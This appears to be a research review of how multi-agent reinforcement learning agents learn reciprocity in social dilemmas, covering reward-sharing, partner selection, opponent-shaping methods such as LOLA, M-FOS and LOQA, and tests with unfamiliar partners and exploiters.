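In the first test, called Hold Out, Baker replaced one agent with another that always cooperated or always defected. The agent under test only watched until the last round, then played the replacement for the first time. RUSP agents usually treated the replacement as they had seen it treat the other player. Selfish agents and RUSP agents trained without noise never learned to do this.

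The second test, Prior Rapport, was harder. The agent under test first played a few rounds with another RUSP agent. This partner then played an unconditional defector, and finally the agent under test played both. It should have cooperated with its old partner and defected against the defector. In some runs it cooperated with the old partner up to 60 per cent more often than with the defector, but Baker describes the behaviour as far from perfect. The behaviour appeared only when training included noise and a large share of earlier policy versions.

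The old partner may have looked bad to the agent under test, because a reciprocal agent defects when it plays a defector. An observer that only counts defections would mark the partner down for this justified punishment. Prior Rapport also mixes two kinds of reciprocity, since the agent under test has already played with one of the two partners it must judge, so Hold Out is cleaner evidence of indirect reciprocity. In later experiments, Baker allowed negative weights, so that some agents gained from others' losses. He found that agents then learned to track reputations much more reliably, but reports this only as an observation to guide future work.

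### Coalitions that leave someone out

Baker also used RUSP in games where agents have to form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents picks another agent or sits out. Two agents that pick each other earn 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the one it picked gains 1. Suppose Alice and Bob have been picking each other and Alice switches to Eve, who picks her back. Until Bob notices and stops picking Alice, he loses 2 and she benefits from her disloyalty, earning 2 from the new pairing and 1 from him.

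Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. RUSP agents formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the episode. The pairs were more stable when training divided agents into separate groups than when every agent shared some reward with every other. With five players, at least one is always left without a partner.

In Oasis, three agents with simulated bodies move around an arena with one source of food. Each agent loses 1 unit of health per step, and the food supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step. This is enough for two agents but not three, so an agent excluded from the food dies. Agents can also attack, which removes 5 units of health from the target. They receive a reward of 1 for each step they survive and a penalty of 100 when they die, after which they are out of play for 100 steps.

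Deaths among selfish agents were spread fairly evenly. With RUSP and a high maximum noise level, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food. The RUSP agents earned more on average and died less often than the selfish agents, though agents that Baker trained in fixed teams of two and one did better still. RUSP agents were also slow to form coalitions in Oasis, where 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes.

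Referees were least convinced by this experiment. In the version they reviewed, average rewards looked similar for all the training methods, and one referee asked in what sense the dilemma had been solved. The question still applies to the published results, because an average does not show that two agents benefit by excluding the third. The food supply made some exclusion unavoidable. But the experiment illustrates that agents can learn to cooperate with an ally and, by the same process, to gang up on an outsider that has done nothing worse than the ally. Baker did not test whether the surviving pair were reciprocating or simply sparing each other out of habit.

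### Choosing whom to play

Another way to change the environment is to let agents choose their partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained selfish Q-learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and its partner got 0. In every round, each agent picked a partner, which could not refuse, and the pair played once. The agents could see everyone's most recent move but no earlier ones. Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to choose moves, and received reward only from the game.

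When Anastassacos and colleagues paired the agents at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting. With partner selection, behaviour went through four phases over 14 runs. At first the agents chose partners badly and defected. By about 2,500 episodes they had learned to seek out cooperators and exploit them. Cooperators were therefore chosen more often, which benefits them in this game because no payoff is negative and an extra round of mutual cooperation adds 3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents increasingly defected against partners whose last move was a defection, and exploitation fell. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at around 10,000 episodes and stabilised after 15,000, when most agents were playing what Anastassacos and colleagues identify as tit-for-tat.

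An agent that sees only its partner's last move has four possible fixed rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the move or do the opposite. Learning to copy, which is tit-for-tat, is therefore less surprising here than it would be in a recurrent network with access to the whole history. The partner had also usually made its last move against a different agent, so the learned behavior is closer to indirect reciprocity than to the tit-for-tat of Axelrod's tournaments.

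Punishing defectors also hurt the copying agents, because an agent that defected against a defector had a defection on its own record, and others then avoided it. Unconditional cooperators did not have this problem, and they earned the most in the third phase. The payoffs also give an agent no obvious reason to single out defectors, since defecting gains 1 and does the same damage to the agent's record whether the partner cooperates or defects. Anastassacos and colleagues were surprised that most agents adopted a strategy that did not earn the highest reward. They argue that tit-for-tat sustained cooperation in the population by making defection unprofitable. This explains why the group benefits from tit-for-tat, but not why each agent learned it.

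The result has held up in other versions of the game. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, a 2023 paper, cites several studies in describing partner selection as a robust mechanism, though it notes that a reputation in the original model depends on a single action. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) studied 20 agents that could not pick a partner, only leave the current one and take whoever came next. The agents first learned to leave defectors, which is easy because leaving carries no penalty, and later learned to cooperate, either unconditionally or by tit-for-tat. In 20 simulations, cooperation reached nearly 80 per cent after 100,000 episodes and levelled off at around 85 per cent in longer runs. Leung and Turrini caution that cooperation might not last under a fixed rate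 of random exploration.

Letting agents leave their partners could also have undermined reciprocity, because a defector can leave before its partner retaliates. *Repeated games with partner choice*, a study of evolving strategies, weighs this against partners' ability to punish defection by leaving. In its simulations, the option to leave raised cooperation substantially.

### How much agents need to see

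All of these learners knew the last move of anyone they might play. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues rebuilt the partner-selection model with 30 agents that remembered only what others had done to them. Direct reciprocity uses this information, but mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent when only choosers updated their preferences about partners, and was a little above 40 per cent when chosen agents did too.

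Leung and colleagues then had one randomly selected agent watch each game. With this change, mutual cooperation rose above 90 per cent, and most agents played tit-for-tat. Agents also chose a wider range of partners, playing about four per episode instead of one or two. In a population of 50, cooperation fell to about 85 per cent, but adding a second observer raised it back above 90 per cent.

Agents can't reciprocate favours that nobody sees, but *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) suggests that they might cope by predicting what others will do. Leung and colleagues' result suggests that in larger groups, a little public information can greatly help agents reciprocate.

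### Cooperation without reciprocators

Partner selection can also produce cooperation among agents that don't reciprocate. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analysed a large population in which each agent has a single probability of cooperating and no memory, so it can't respond to its partner's actions. A fixed rule keeps two agents together if both cooperated and otherwise gives the learning agent a new partner.

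Let c be the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to the partner. For games of two rounds, the average learner becomes more cooperative when

b × variance of the population's cooperation probabilities > 2c

An agent loses c in each round that it cooperates. In return, it may keep a partner that has just cooperated, and such a partner is likely to be more cooperative than a random replacement. The size of this advantage depends on how much the agents differ. If they are all alike, a replacement is as good as the old partner, so cooperating brings no return. The variance of a set of probabilities is at most a quarter, so b must be more than eight times c for cooperation to be worthwhile in the two-round game. The required ratio is lower in longer games.

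A rule that keeps two agents together only if both defected works equally well over two rounds, because it keeps defectors paired with each other. Always staying and always switching both lead to defection. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the two selective rules split the population into a cooperative cluster and a defecting one. Russell and colleagues started these simulations with a variance of 0.05, although their payoffs required about 0.067. Random variation in learning presumably made up the difference, since they found that faster, and therefore noisier, learning could create a cooperative cluster even when all agents began alike.

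The reciprocity here is in the matching rule, which gives cooperators more time with one another. A cooperative population is therefore weak evidence that its members have learned to reciprocate. To test whether they have, an experimenter would have to take agents out of the population and pair them with cooperators and defectors that they can't leave.

### What the designer still supplies

Neither method specifies when an agent should retaliate, but both depend on design choices that make conditional cooperation worth learning. With RUSP, the designer decides how agents share rewards, how much noise to add and which past policies to bring back. When both agents received the same noisy table instead of separate ones, they learned to defect rather than reciprocate. The designer must also control every agent's reward during training. Baker's training algorithm used the true weights and everyone's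 noisy tables to estimate future reward, although the agents' policies did not receive this information.

These choices are less specific to one game than a niceness score or a simulator for amTFT. Baker used the same procedure for drawing weights in matrix games, grid worlds and Oasis, says it needed little tuning, and didn't have to define cooperation in any of them. This is the best argument for calling the result learned reciprocity. But he measured reciprocity only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the claim that the procedure works across games is stronger for cooperation in general than for reciprocity.

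With partner selection, the designer decides who can refuse a game, who can leave and whose past is visible. The agents are selfish in training and in use, so the designer doesn't have to alter their rewards. But partner selection is part of the game, and agents that keep learning after they can no longer choose partners have a strong incentive to defect again. RUSP changes only the training, so its agents can keep reciprocating with strangers in an ordinary game, provided that they stop learning first or that reciprocity still increases their reward there.

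In both cases the designer gives up control over the details. The designer of an amTFT agent chooses the formula that determines how long it punishes, but a RUSP agent has no setting for forgiveness. Making one more forgiving would mean changing the training conditions, retraining and testing the result.

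## Do agents that anticipate or infer a partner's learning become reciprocal?

RUSP and partner selection change the conditions in which ordinary learning algorithms train. A designer can also leave the game and its rewards unchanged and modify the algorithm so that an agent accounts for how its partner learns. The Reciprocator needs an intrinsic reward to shape its partners, whereas older research derives opponent shaping from the game's own rewards, since even a selfish agent benefits from a cooperative partner.

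### Looking one learning step ahead

The method that started this research was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the agent's expected reward, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two players' policies, the numbers that training adjusts. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises this reward, on the assumption that θ₂ will stay where it is. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

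V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step the partner would take next if it were a naive learner with learning rate η. The partner's reward V₂ depends on how the agent plays, so its next step does too, and LOLA differentiates through that step. For small steps, the agent moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy by how much the agent can alter the partner's next update.

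In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second term favours something like tit-for-tat. Suppose the partner cooperates with the same probability c in every round, and the agent cooperates with probability p after the partner has cooperated and q after it has defected. The agent's degree of reciprocity is then p − q. With the payoffs from the first section and a long game without discounting, raising c from 0 to 1 changes the partner's average payoff by 4(p − q) − 2 and the agent's by 4 − 2(p − q).

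Suppose c, p and q all start at 0.5. The first term of the update is −1 for both p and q, because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and each probability applies in half the rounds. The second term is 16η for p and −16η for q. If η is 0.1, the totals are 0.6 and −2.6, so the agent becomes more likely to return cooperation and much less likely to forgive defection. A naive learner would lower p and q equally. Once p − q passes 0.5, the partner earns more by cooperating, and its learning algorithm makes it more cooperative.

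Foerster and colleagues ran this experiment 50 times with exact gradients. LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent and averaged −1.06 per round, where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. Naive pairs averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, as deep learners must, the probability of tit-for-tat fell to 66 per cent and the average reward to −1.17.

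A selfish designer would also have reason to choose LOLA. Against a naive learner, switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28. Against a LOLA agent, the same switch raised it from −1.54 to −1.04. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54, so they did not share the gains from cooperation equally.

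LOLA requires its partner's parameters, reward function, learning rule and learning rate. In Coins, when LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from taking every coin. Estimation is difficult partly because many different sets of network weights produce the same behaviour.

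The method also assumes that each agent's partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet because each is trying to shape the other's learning. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced another revision, POLA, which removed LOLA's dependence on how a network encodes its policy.

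### Steering a partner over many updates

LOLA anticipates only a step or so of its partner's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presents M-FOS, which treats the whole course of the partner's learning as one long game. At each move in this game, M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode, after which the partner updates its own policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains M-FOS to maximise its total reward over all the episodes, which in the matrix games meant 100 updates.

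M-FOS doesn't need the partner's learning rule because it can observe its effects. In the matrix games, it receives the five probabilities that make up the partner's policy, while in larger games it uses records of play.

M-FOS discovered extortion when playing against naive learners. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described extortion mathematically in 2012. For example, an extortioner might cooperate with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Its degree of reciprocity is 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.5, so a selfish partner does best by always cooperating. With the payoffs from the first section, the partner then averages 1.2 per round and the extortioner 2.4, because the extortioner still defects in one round out of five.

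More generally, if the strategy returns cooperation with probability r, the extortioner earns (2 − r) / (2r − 1) times as much as its partner. When r is 1, the two earn the same, and the strategy is tit-for-tat except for its opening move. Extortion is therefore a kind of reciprocity in which the agent returns enough cooperation to make cooperating worthwhile and keeps the rest of the gains. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), once a naive learner was cooperating consistently, M-FOS switched between extorting it and defecting outright.

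M-FOS can produce extortion or fair reciprocity, depending on which agents it trains with. Lu and colleagues first trained each M-FOS agent only against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. By the end of training, the agents reciprocated and earned more than pairs of LOLA agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also distinguishes between exploiting naive learners and reciprocating in self-play.

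### Changing what the partner expects

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) shapes a partner's behaviour through the partner's Q-values. It assumes that the partner chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's Q-value. The partner therefore cooperates half the time if cooperating and defecting have equal Q-values, and 73 per cent of the time if the Q-value of cooperating is higher by 1.

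The agent can change these Q-values because they include rewards that depend on how the agent responds to the partner. The partner's Q-value for defection falls if the agent defects more often after the partner defects, and its Q-value for cooperation rises if the agent cooperates more often after the partner cooperates. LOQA adds a term to the ordinary policy gradient that pushes the partner's estimated action probabilities towards actions that benefit the agent. This avoids simulating the partner's learning steps, so training takes less computation. LOQA agents learned a three-by-three version of Coins in 2 hours, compared with 8 hours for POLA on the same kind of processor.

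In that game, two LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 each, close to the 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against a partner that always defected, LOQA lost only 0.05. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat, but prolonged training made the policy worse. Once both players always cooperated, the agents rarely experienced defection and became less likely to retaliate. Training against earlier versions of the agent partly counteracts this. In Coins, agents trained without these earlier versions cooperated less with each other and were easier for a defector to exploit.

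Some of the same researchers also developed a related method, Advantage Alignment (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), and have applied it to language models.

| Method | What it tries to change | What it needs to know about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | The next learning step | Parameters or an estimate of them, reward function, learning rule and learning rate |
| M-FOS | The course of learning over many updates | Current policy or records of play |
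| LOQA | Q-values | Reward function and Q-values, or an estimate of them |

### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

None of these methods has an explicit preference for fairness, so it is not obvious why two selfish shapers should end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers a three-step explanation based on memory-one strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

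First, an agent that can observe a naive learner's updates learns to extort it. This happened even when the agent began by always defecting. If the naive learner occasionally cooperates, the agent gains by rewarding it, because the learner then cooperates more often. Press and Dyson's formula closely fitted the policies the agents learned, but not randomly chosen ones.

Next, suppose two extortioners play each other, and both return cooperation with probability 0.8 and never cooperate after a defection. On average, cooperation shrinks by a fifth each round until both players always defect. But each player faces a partner with a degree of reciprocity of 0.8, so each would gain by cooperating more. Training therefore raises their probabilities of returning cooperation until they stop extorting and cooperate fully.

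In the final step, the agents train in a group of naive learners and other learning-aware agents. Retaliation increases an agent's reward against the naive learners, though not against partners that already reciprocate, and the other learning-aware agents make extortion unrewarding. Mixed groups reached robust cooperation in 32 runs with different random starting points, while groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection.

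Tit-for-tat was not stable in these mixed groups either. Agents that started with it drifted to a policy that shaped naive learners faster, although they still cooperated fully with each other.

This account also explains LOLA's success. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. When it looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated partner still behaves much like the real one, which is itself an extortioner, so the agent is pushed both to extort and to cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues extended LOLA's look-ahead to 20 steps, the pairs earned little. A new naive learner paired with one of these policies learned to cooperate on unfair terms, so the two LOLA agents had not been defecting unconditionally and had presumably been trying to extort each other. Restoring some of the ordinary policy gradient improved the result.

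### Learning from a longer memory

Meulemans and colleagues also developed a training rule for deep networks, called COALA-PG. The agent is a recurrent network whose memory spans many episodes, so it can track how its partner's behaviour changes across them without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) had already simplified M-FOS into a single network of this kind, but trained it with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network instead of calculating a gradient.

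The main difficulty is that naive learners update on batches of games. If a partner learns from 16 games played in parallel, one action by the agent contributes only about a sixteenth of the partner's update, but that update affects all 16 of the next games. COALA-PG balances the two effects. M-FOS's training rule overweights the current game by a factor equal to the batch size, which obscures the small signal that shaping the partner works.

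In the Prisoner's Dilemma, COALA-PG agents played naive learners three quarters of the time and each other the rest of the time. Without being told which kind of partner they had, they learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate with each other. When the same network was trained with M-FOS's rule, the whole group defected. M-FOS had succeeded in this game before, but with simple policies and exact payoffs.

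COALA-PG agents had similar success in a two-player version of Cleanup on a five-by-four grid. They divided the cleaning more fairly among themselves than agents trained by the older methods and attacked one another less. They made naive partners do more of the cleaning, but those partners also earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. The naive partners learned this game too slowly from scratch, so in the mixed groups they started as copies of the COALA-PG agents.

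LOLA, M-FOS and LOQA showed that selfish agents can learn to reciprocate, but all three depended on specialized mechanisms. Research on explicit shaping continues, and Lee and colleagues developed update rules for it in 2026. But another result from that year casts doubt on whether specialized mechanisms are necessary.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool of strangers

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped both naive learners and memory across episodes in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are small recurrent networks that remember only the current 100-round game. The networks' weights stay fixed during the game, but their behaviour can change because each move depends on everything that has happened so far. Weis and colleagues argue that a partner can shape this in-context learning much as LOLA shapes weight updates.

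Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one strategy. Weis and colleagues generated each such strategy by drawing its five probabilities of cooperating at random between 0 and 1. The agents received no labels identifying their partners and no reward beyond the game's payoffs, which were half those in the first section.

Most of the random strategies are not worth cooperating with. If they responded only to the agent's previous move, one in eight would have a degree of reciprocity above 0.5. A good agent therefore has to work out from the first few rounds whether cooperation is worthwhile.

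Weis and colleagues tested advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method without any shaping term, and their own algorithm, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. The network first learns from 200,000 games between random memory-one strategies. Before acting, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move, then makes the moves with better predicted outcomes more likely. It plays 20,000 games, retrains the network on all the games so far, and repeats the process 30 times.

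With both algorithms, the learning agents converged to cooperation with each other (averaged over 10 runs). Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse.

| Training condition | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Random strategies in the pool, no labels | Cooperation |
| Random strategies in the pool, partners identified at the start | Mutual defection |
| No random strategies in the pool | Mutual defection |

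When Weis and colleagues identified the partner, they gave the agent either the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy or a marker for another learner. With this information, an agent can learn a separate policy for each kind of partner, so its games with other learners become the familiar case of two naive learners, which ends in defection. Without labels, the habits an agent develops against random strategies carry over to its first rounds with another learner. Baker found something similar in his experiments with RUSP, where agents did not become reciprocal when they could read their relationship from an accurate table.

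Removing the random strategies also removed the need to identify partners. For PPI, this comparison changed two things at once, because Weis and colleagues replaced the preliminary games with random sequences of moves. The A2C result does not have this complication.

### Testing the mechanism step by step

The collapse under both changes fits the proposed explanation but does not establish it, so Weis and colleagues also built up the mechanism in stages.

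A PPI agent was first trained only against random memory-one strategies. When it later played against fixed strategies, it identified them and switched to the best response within a single game.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting how it adapted to get it to cooperate on unequal terms. On the payoff scale of the first section, where mutual cooperation gives 2, the new PPI agent earned about 1.8 per round. The A2C version earned about 2.5 and played irregularly, which Weis and colleagues suspect was a more complex way of exploiting that particular opponent.

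They then paired two agents that had both learned extortion. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and weight updates between games strengthened the change. The PPI pairs ended up cooperating. The A2C pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

Partway through training with the full pool, both kinds of agent tried to extort other learners at the start of a game, and cooperation rose as the game went on.

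This is unusually direct evidence for a mechanism, because each stage uses the product of the previous one. The weak point is the third stage with A2C. Mutual extortion can lead to cooperation without sustaining it, and the random strategies in the full pool may be what stabilises it. Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI training has certain kinds of equilibria, in which each agent's predictions match the behaviour they lead to, but they do not prove that these equilibria are cooperative.

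### Reciprocal, or cooperative with its own kind?

Training against random memory-one strategies rewards an agent for finding the best response to each. Defecting is the best response to both an unconditional defector and an unconditional cooperator. An agent that had learned this perfectly would soon defect against both, and its partner contrast would be close to zero in a long enough test. When tested partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents did defect heavily against fixed partners that were unlike tit-for-tat.

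These agents therefore seem to base their cooperation on how responsive a partner is, whereas reciprocity usually depends on how cooperative the partner is. Unlike tit-for-tat, such an agent would exploit a partner that always cooperates. With a responsive partner, however, it needs to reward cooperation and punish defection, because otherwise it could not shape the partner. This behaviour could fairly be called "strategic reciprocity", since it looks reciprocal only while the agent can gain from it.

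The agents might also have learned to recognise each other, perhaps by a typical sequence of opening moves, and to cooperate only after seeing it. The experiment with labels counts against recognition as the cause of cooperation, because agents that could identify other learners from the start ended up defecting, but recognition may still play a part in the finished policy. An experimenter could test this by pairing agents from separate training runs, or by making one partner defect for a few rounds in the middle of a cooperative game. The other agent would be reciprocating if it retaliated and later forgave, but not if it kept cooperating throughout or never cooperated again.

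### How far evidence from one game goes

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result offers a scalable route to cooperation, since large language models already learn in context and train on varied data. So far the evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where five random numbers define a partner and a reasonable share of such partners respond to how the agent treats them. This advantage would be hard to reproduce in other games. In Coins, a network with random weights mostly wanders, which gives an agent no reason to learn under what conditions cooperation is beneficial. A designer would need some other source of partners that respond to good or bad treatment.

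COALA-PG's results in the small Cleanup game make it more plausible that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation beyond matrix games. But those results come from agents that observed their partners' weight updates, and the naive partners needed a head start.

The fixed length of the games may matter too. In a game of 100 rounds, a partner cannot punish defection in the last round. If both players expect defection there, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning extends to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds enough to approximate an endless game for networks as small as theirs. A larger network might learn to count the rounds, so the experiment would be worth repeating with games of uncertain length before relying on the result for more capable agents.

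### Punishing a partner for how it learns

Designers can also write reciprocity into the learning process by hand. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between the people who deploy the agents. Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), learns a policy that maximises the players' total reward, and it punishes a partner that does not seem to be learning the same thing.

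amTFT compares its partner's actions with a finished cooperative policy, but L-TFT is still learning when it has to judge its partner. A well-meaning partner that has only just begun to learn also makes harmful moves. At the end of each 20-step episode, L-TFT therefore compares two explanations of the partner's recent actions. One is that the partner is learning to maximise total reward while exploring at random to some unknown degree. The other is a flexible model that can fit almost any behaviour. If the cooperative explanation fits clearly worse, L-TFT spends the next episode playing a policy that it has trained to minimise the partner's reward.

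Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. L-TFT also learned to cooperate with an exploiter, and the exploiter with it, even though the exploiter simulated L-TFT's test and acted selfishly whenever it expected to escape detection. Against a naive selfish learner, L-TFT kept punishing, and both players earned little. LOLA, by contrast, got more cooperation out of naive learners by adjusting its behaviour to their next update.

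The designer has to decide how much evidence L-TFT needs before it punishes. Clifton and Riché compared settings over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two lenient agents averaged −1.11 each, while two strict ones averaged −1.28 and −1.20, presumably because they punished each other by mistake more often. But an exploiter that knew the lenient setting earned −0.98 against a lenient agent, which earned only −1.41. The same exploiter earned −1.81 against a strict agent, which earned −0.91. All of these pairs eventually converged to mutual cooperation, so the losses came early in the game.

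L-TFT avoids the feuds that can trap two copies of amTFT because agents announce when they are punishing. An L-TFT agent does not retaliate against an announced punishment or count it as evidence of defection. This requires honest announcements, since a partner could falsely claim to be punishing and defect without being punished. L-TFT also needs to know the partner's rewards, and the designers have to agree on what the agents should maximise. Clifton and Riché consider knowing the partner's rewards perhaps their most restrictive assumption, because a partner might misrepresent its rewards to get a better deal from the cooperative policy.

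## How do trained and hand-written reciprocators fare against unfamiliar partners?

Two L-TFT agents avoid feuds because both announce when they are punishing. A partner from another designer may not send or recognise that signal, so each would treat the other's punishments as defections. Agents that train together can also develop similar conventions that no one programmed. Self-play will not reveal whether an agent relies on such conventions, because a copy of the agent always shares them.

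Self-play also confines an agent to situations that its own behaviour creates. If two copies cooperate from the start, neither has to respond to a theft or decide how long to punish. Handshake strategies for the IPD are an extreme case. They open with a fixed sequence of moves, then cooperate with partners that played the same sequence and defect against all others, so two copies cooperate almost perfectly.

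An experiment in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* gives an idea of how misleading self-play can be. Khan, Willi and colleagues trained three kinds of opponent-shaping agent against naive learners in a grid-based version of the Prisoner's Dilemma: M-FOS, Shaper (a recurrent network that remembers earlier episodes) and the Good Shepherd (which has no memory). They then froze the agents' weights and paired the agents with each other.

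| Pair | Rewards per episode |
|---|---|
| Two Shapers | 16.5 each |
| Two M-FOS agents | 16.3 each |
| Shaper and M-FOS | 7.3 and 5.1 |
| Two Good Shepherds | 0 each |
| Shaper and Good Shepherd | 28.6 and 20.2 |
| M-FOS and Good Shepherd | 1.4 and 1.9 |

Two Shapers did well together, as did two M-FOS agents, but a Shaper paired with an M-FOS agent earned little more than two naive learners, who got 5.6 each. The Good Shepherd earned nothing when paired with another Good Shepherd and had its best result with Shaper. Self-play scores would not have predicted either outcome.

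### Three tests with strangers

The simplest test pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. If they do worse than agents that trained together, they probably depend on private conventions. But a good result doesn't establish reciprocity, since unconditional cooperators from different runs would do just as well. The runs also share an algorithm, a network design and a reward, so their agents may have the same weaknesses.

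An experimenter can instead use held-out partners, whose policies the agent did not encounter in training. Baker's unconditional cooperator and defector are the simplest examples. Because the experimenter knows exactly what such a partner does, they can change one thing at a time, for instance by having it defect for three rounds and then cooperate again. However, the results cover only the partners chosen, and some are more familiar than others. For example, a new random memory-one strategy differs from the ones in Weis and colleagues' training pool only in its five numbers.

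Partners can also be unfamiliar in how they learn. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper in the IPD against naive learners that kept updating, then tested it against ones that stopped updating after two episodes. Shaper defected, even when the frozen partner was fully cooperative. Cooperating no longer benefited Shaper once the partner could not learn from it. Testing only with partners that keep learning would not have revealed this behavior.

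The third test is to freeze the agent and train a new one, an exploiter, to earn as much as possible against it. An exploiter can find weaknesses that nobody thought to look for. If it ends up cooperating, cooperation was the most rewarding response its training could find. amTFT passed this kind of test in Coins. Weis and colleagues' agents, tested partway through their training, failed because an exploiter learned to extort them.

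An exploiter's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because its training may have gone badly, as it did when Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the experiment in Pong. An agent that always defects also leaves an exploiter with little to gain, so to count as a reciprocator, an agent has to both resist the exploiter and cooperate with a cooperative stranger.

### Trained against hand-designed strategies

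Harper and colleagues ran a large IPD tournament that included both trained and hand-designed strategies. They entered 176 strategies, with 200 rounds in each match, and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0.

The trained strategies were lookup tables, small neural networks and other compact programs whose parameters were set by training. Most came from an evolutionary algorithm that by default ran for 500 generations, each time keeping the 10 best of 40 variants and making new variants from them. The neural networks had one hidden layer and took hand-picked features as input, such as the opponent's first move and total number of defections. Although these strategies were learned, they differ greatly from a deep network that learns from pixels alone.

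The trained strategies took the top 11 places. The best hand-designed entry was DBS (Desired Belief Strategy), which models its opponent's behaviour and was designed for games with noise. Tit-for-tat never won. In a second tournament, each move had a 5 per cent chance of being flipped. The table gives the average score per round of some leading strategies.

| Strategy | Origin | No noise | 5 per cent noise |
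|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Trained without noise | 2.96 | Not in the top 15 |
| Finite-state machine | Trained with noise | 2.92 | 2.52 |
| Neural network | Trained without noise | 2.91 | 2.41 |
| Neural network | Trained with noise | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| DBS | Designed by hand for noise | 2.86 | 2.57 |
| Omega tit-for-tat | Designed by hand for noise | 2.84 | 2.39 |

When noise was added, DBS, a hand-designed strategy, took first place, and the previous winner, a lookup table, dropped out of the leading group. The table chooses its move from the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, which are a poor guide when noise has flipped a few of them. Strategies trained with noise performed much better. But DBS took six times as long to run as the noise-trained finite-state machine, and it did not win when the noise was only 1 per cent.

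The leading strategies never defected first, retaliated quickly and settled into cooperation with one another, but not all of them were fair. One trained entry was a memory-one strategy with the following probabilities of cooperating.

| Opening | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |

The agent forgives about half of the defections against it, but once it has defected on a cooperator, it keeps defecting for as long as the partner keeps cooperating. In a game without noise, it would never discover that it could exploit an unconditional cooperator, and its partner contrast would look excellent. With noise, a single accidental defection would be enough to start the exploitation.

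The trained strategies had learned to score well against the same library of strategies that supplied the tournament's opponents, and Harper and colleagues describe no opponents reserved for testing. Most of the trained strategies had used an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several others, so a few opponents were new to them. But an average over 175 opponents shows little about how a strategy treated those few. Some of the trained strategies may have learned to recognise members of the library. Harper and colleagues found that using the opening rounds improved results and took this to mean that first impressions matter, but those rounds would also help a strategy identify a known opponent.

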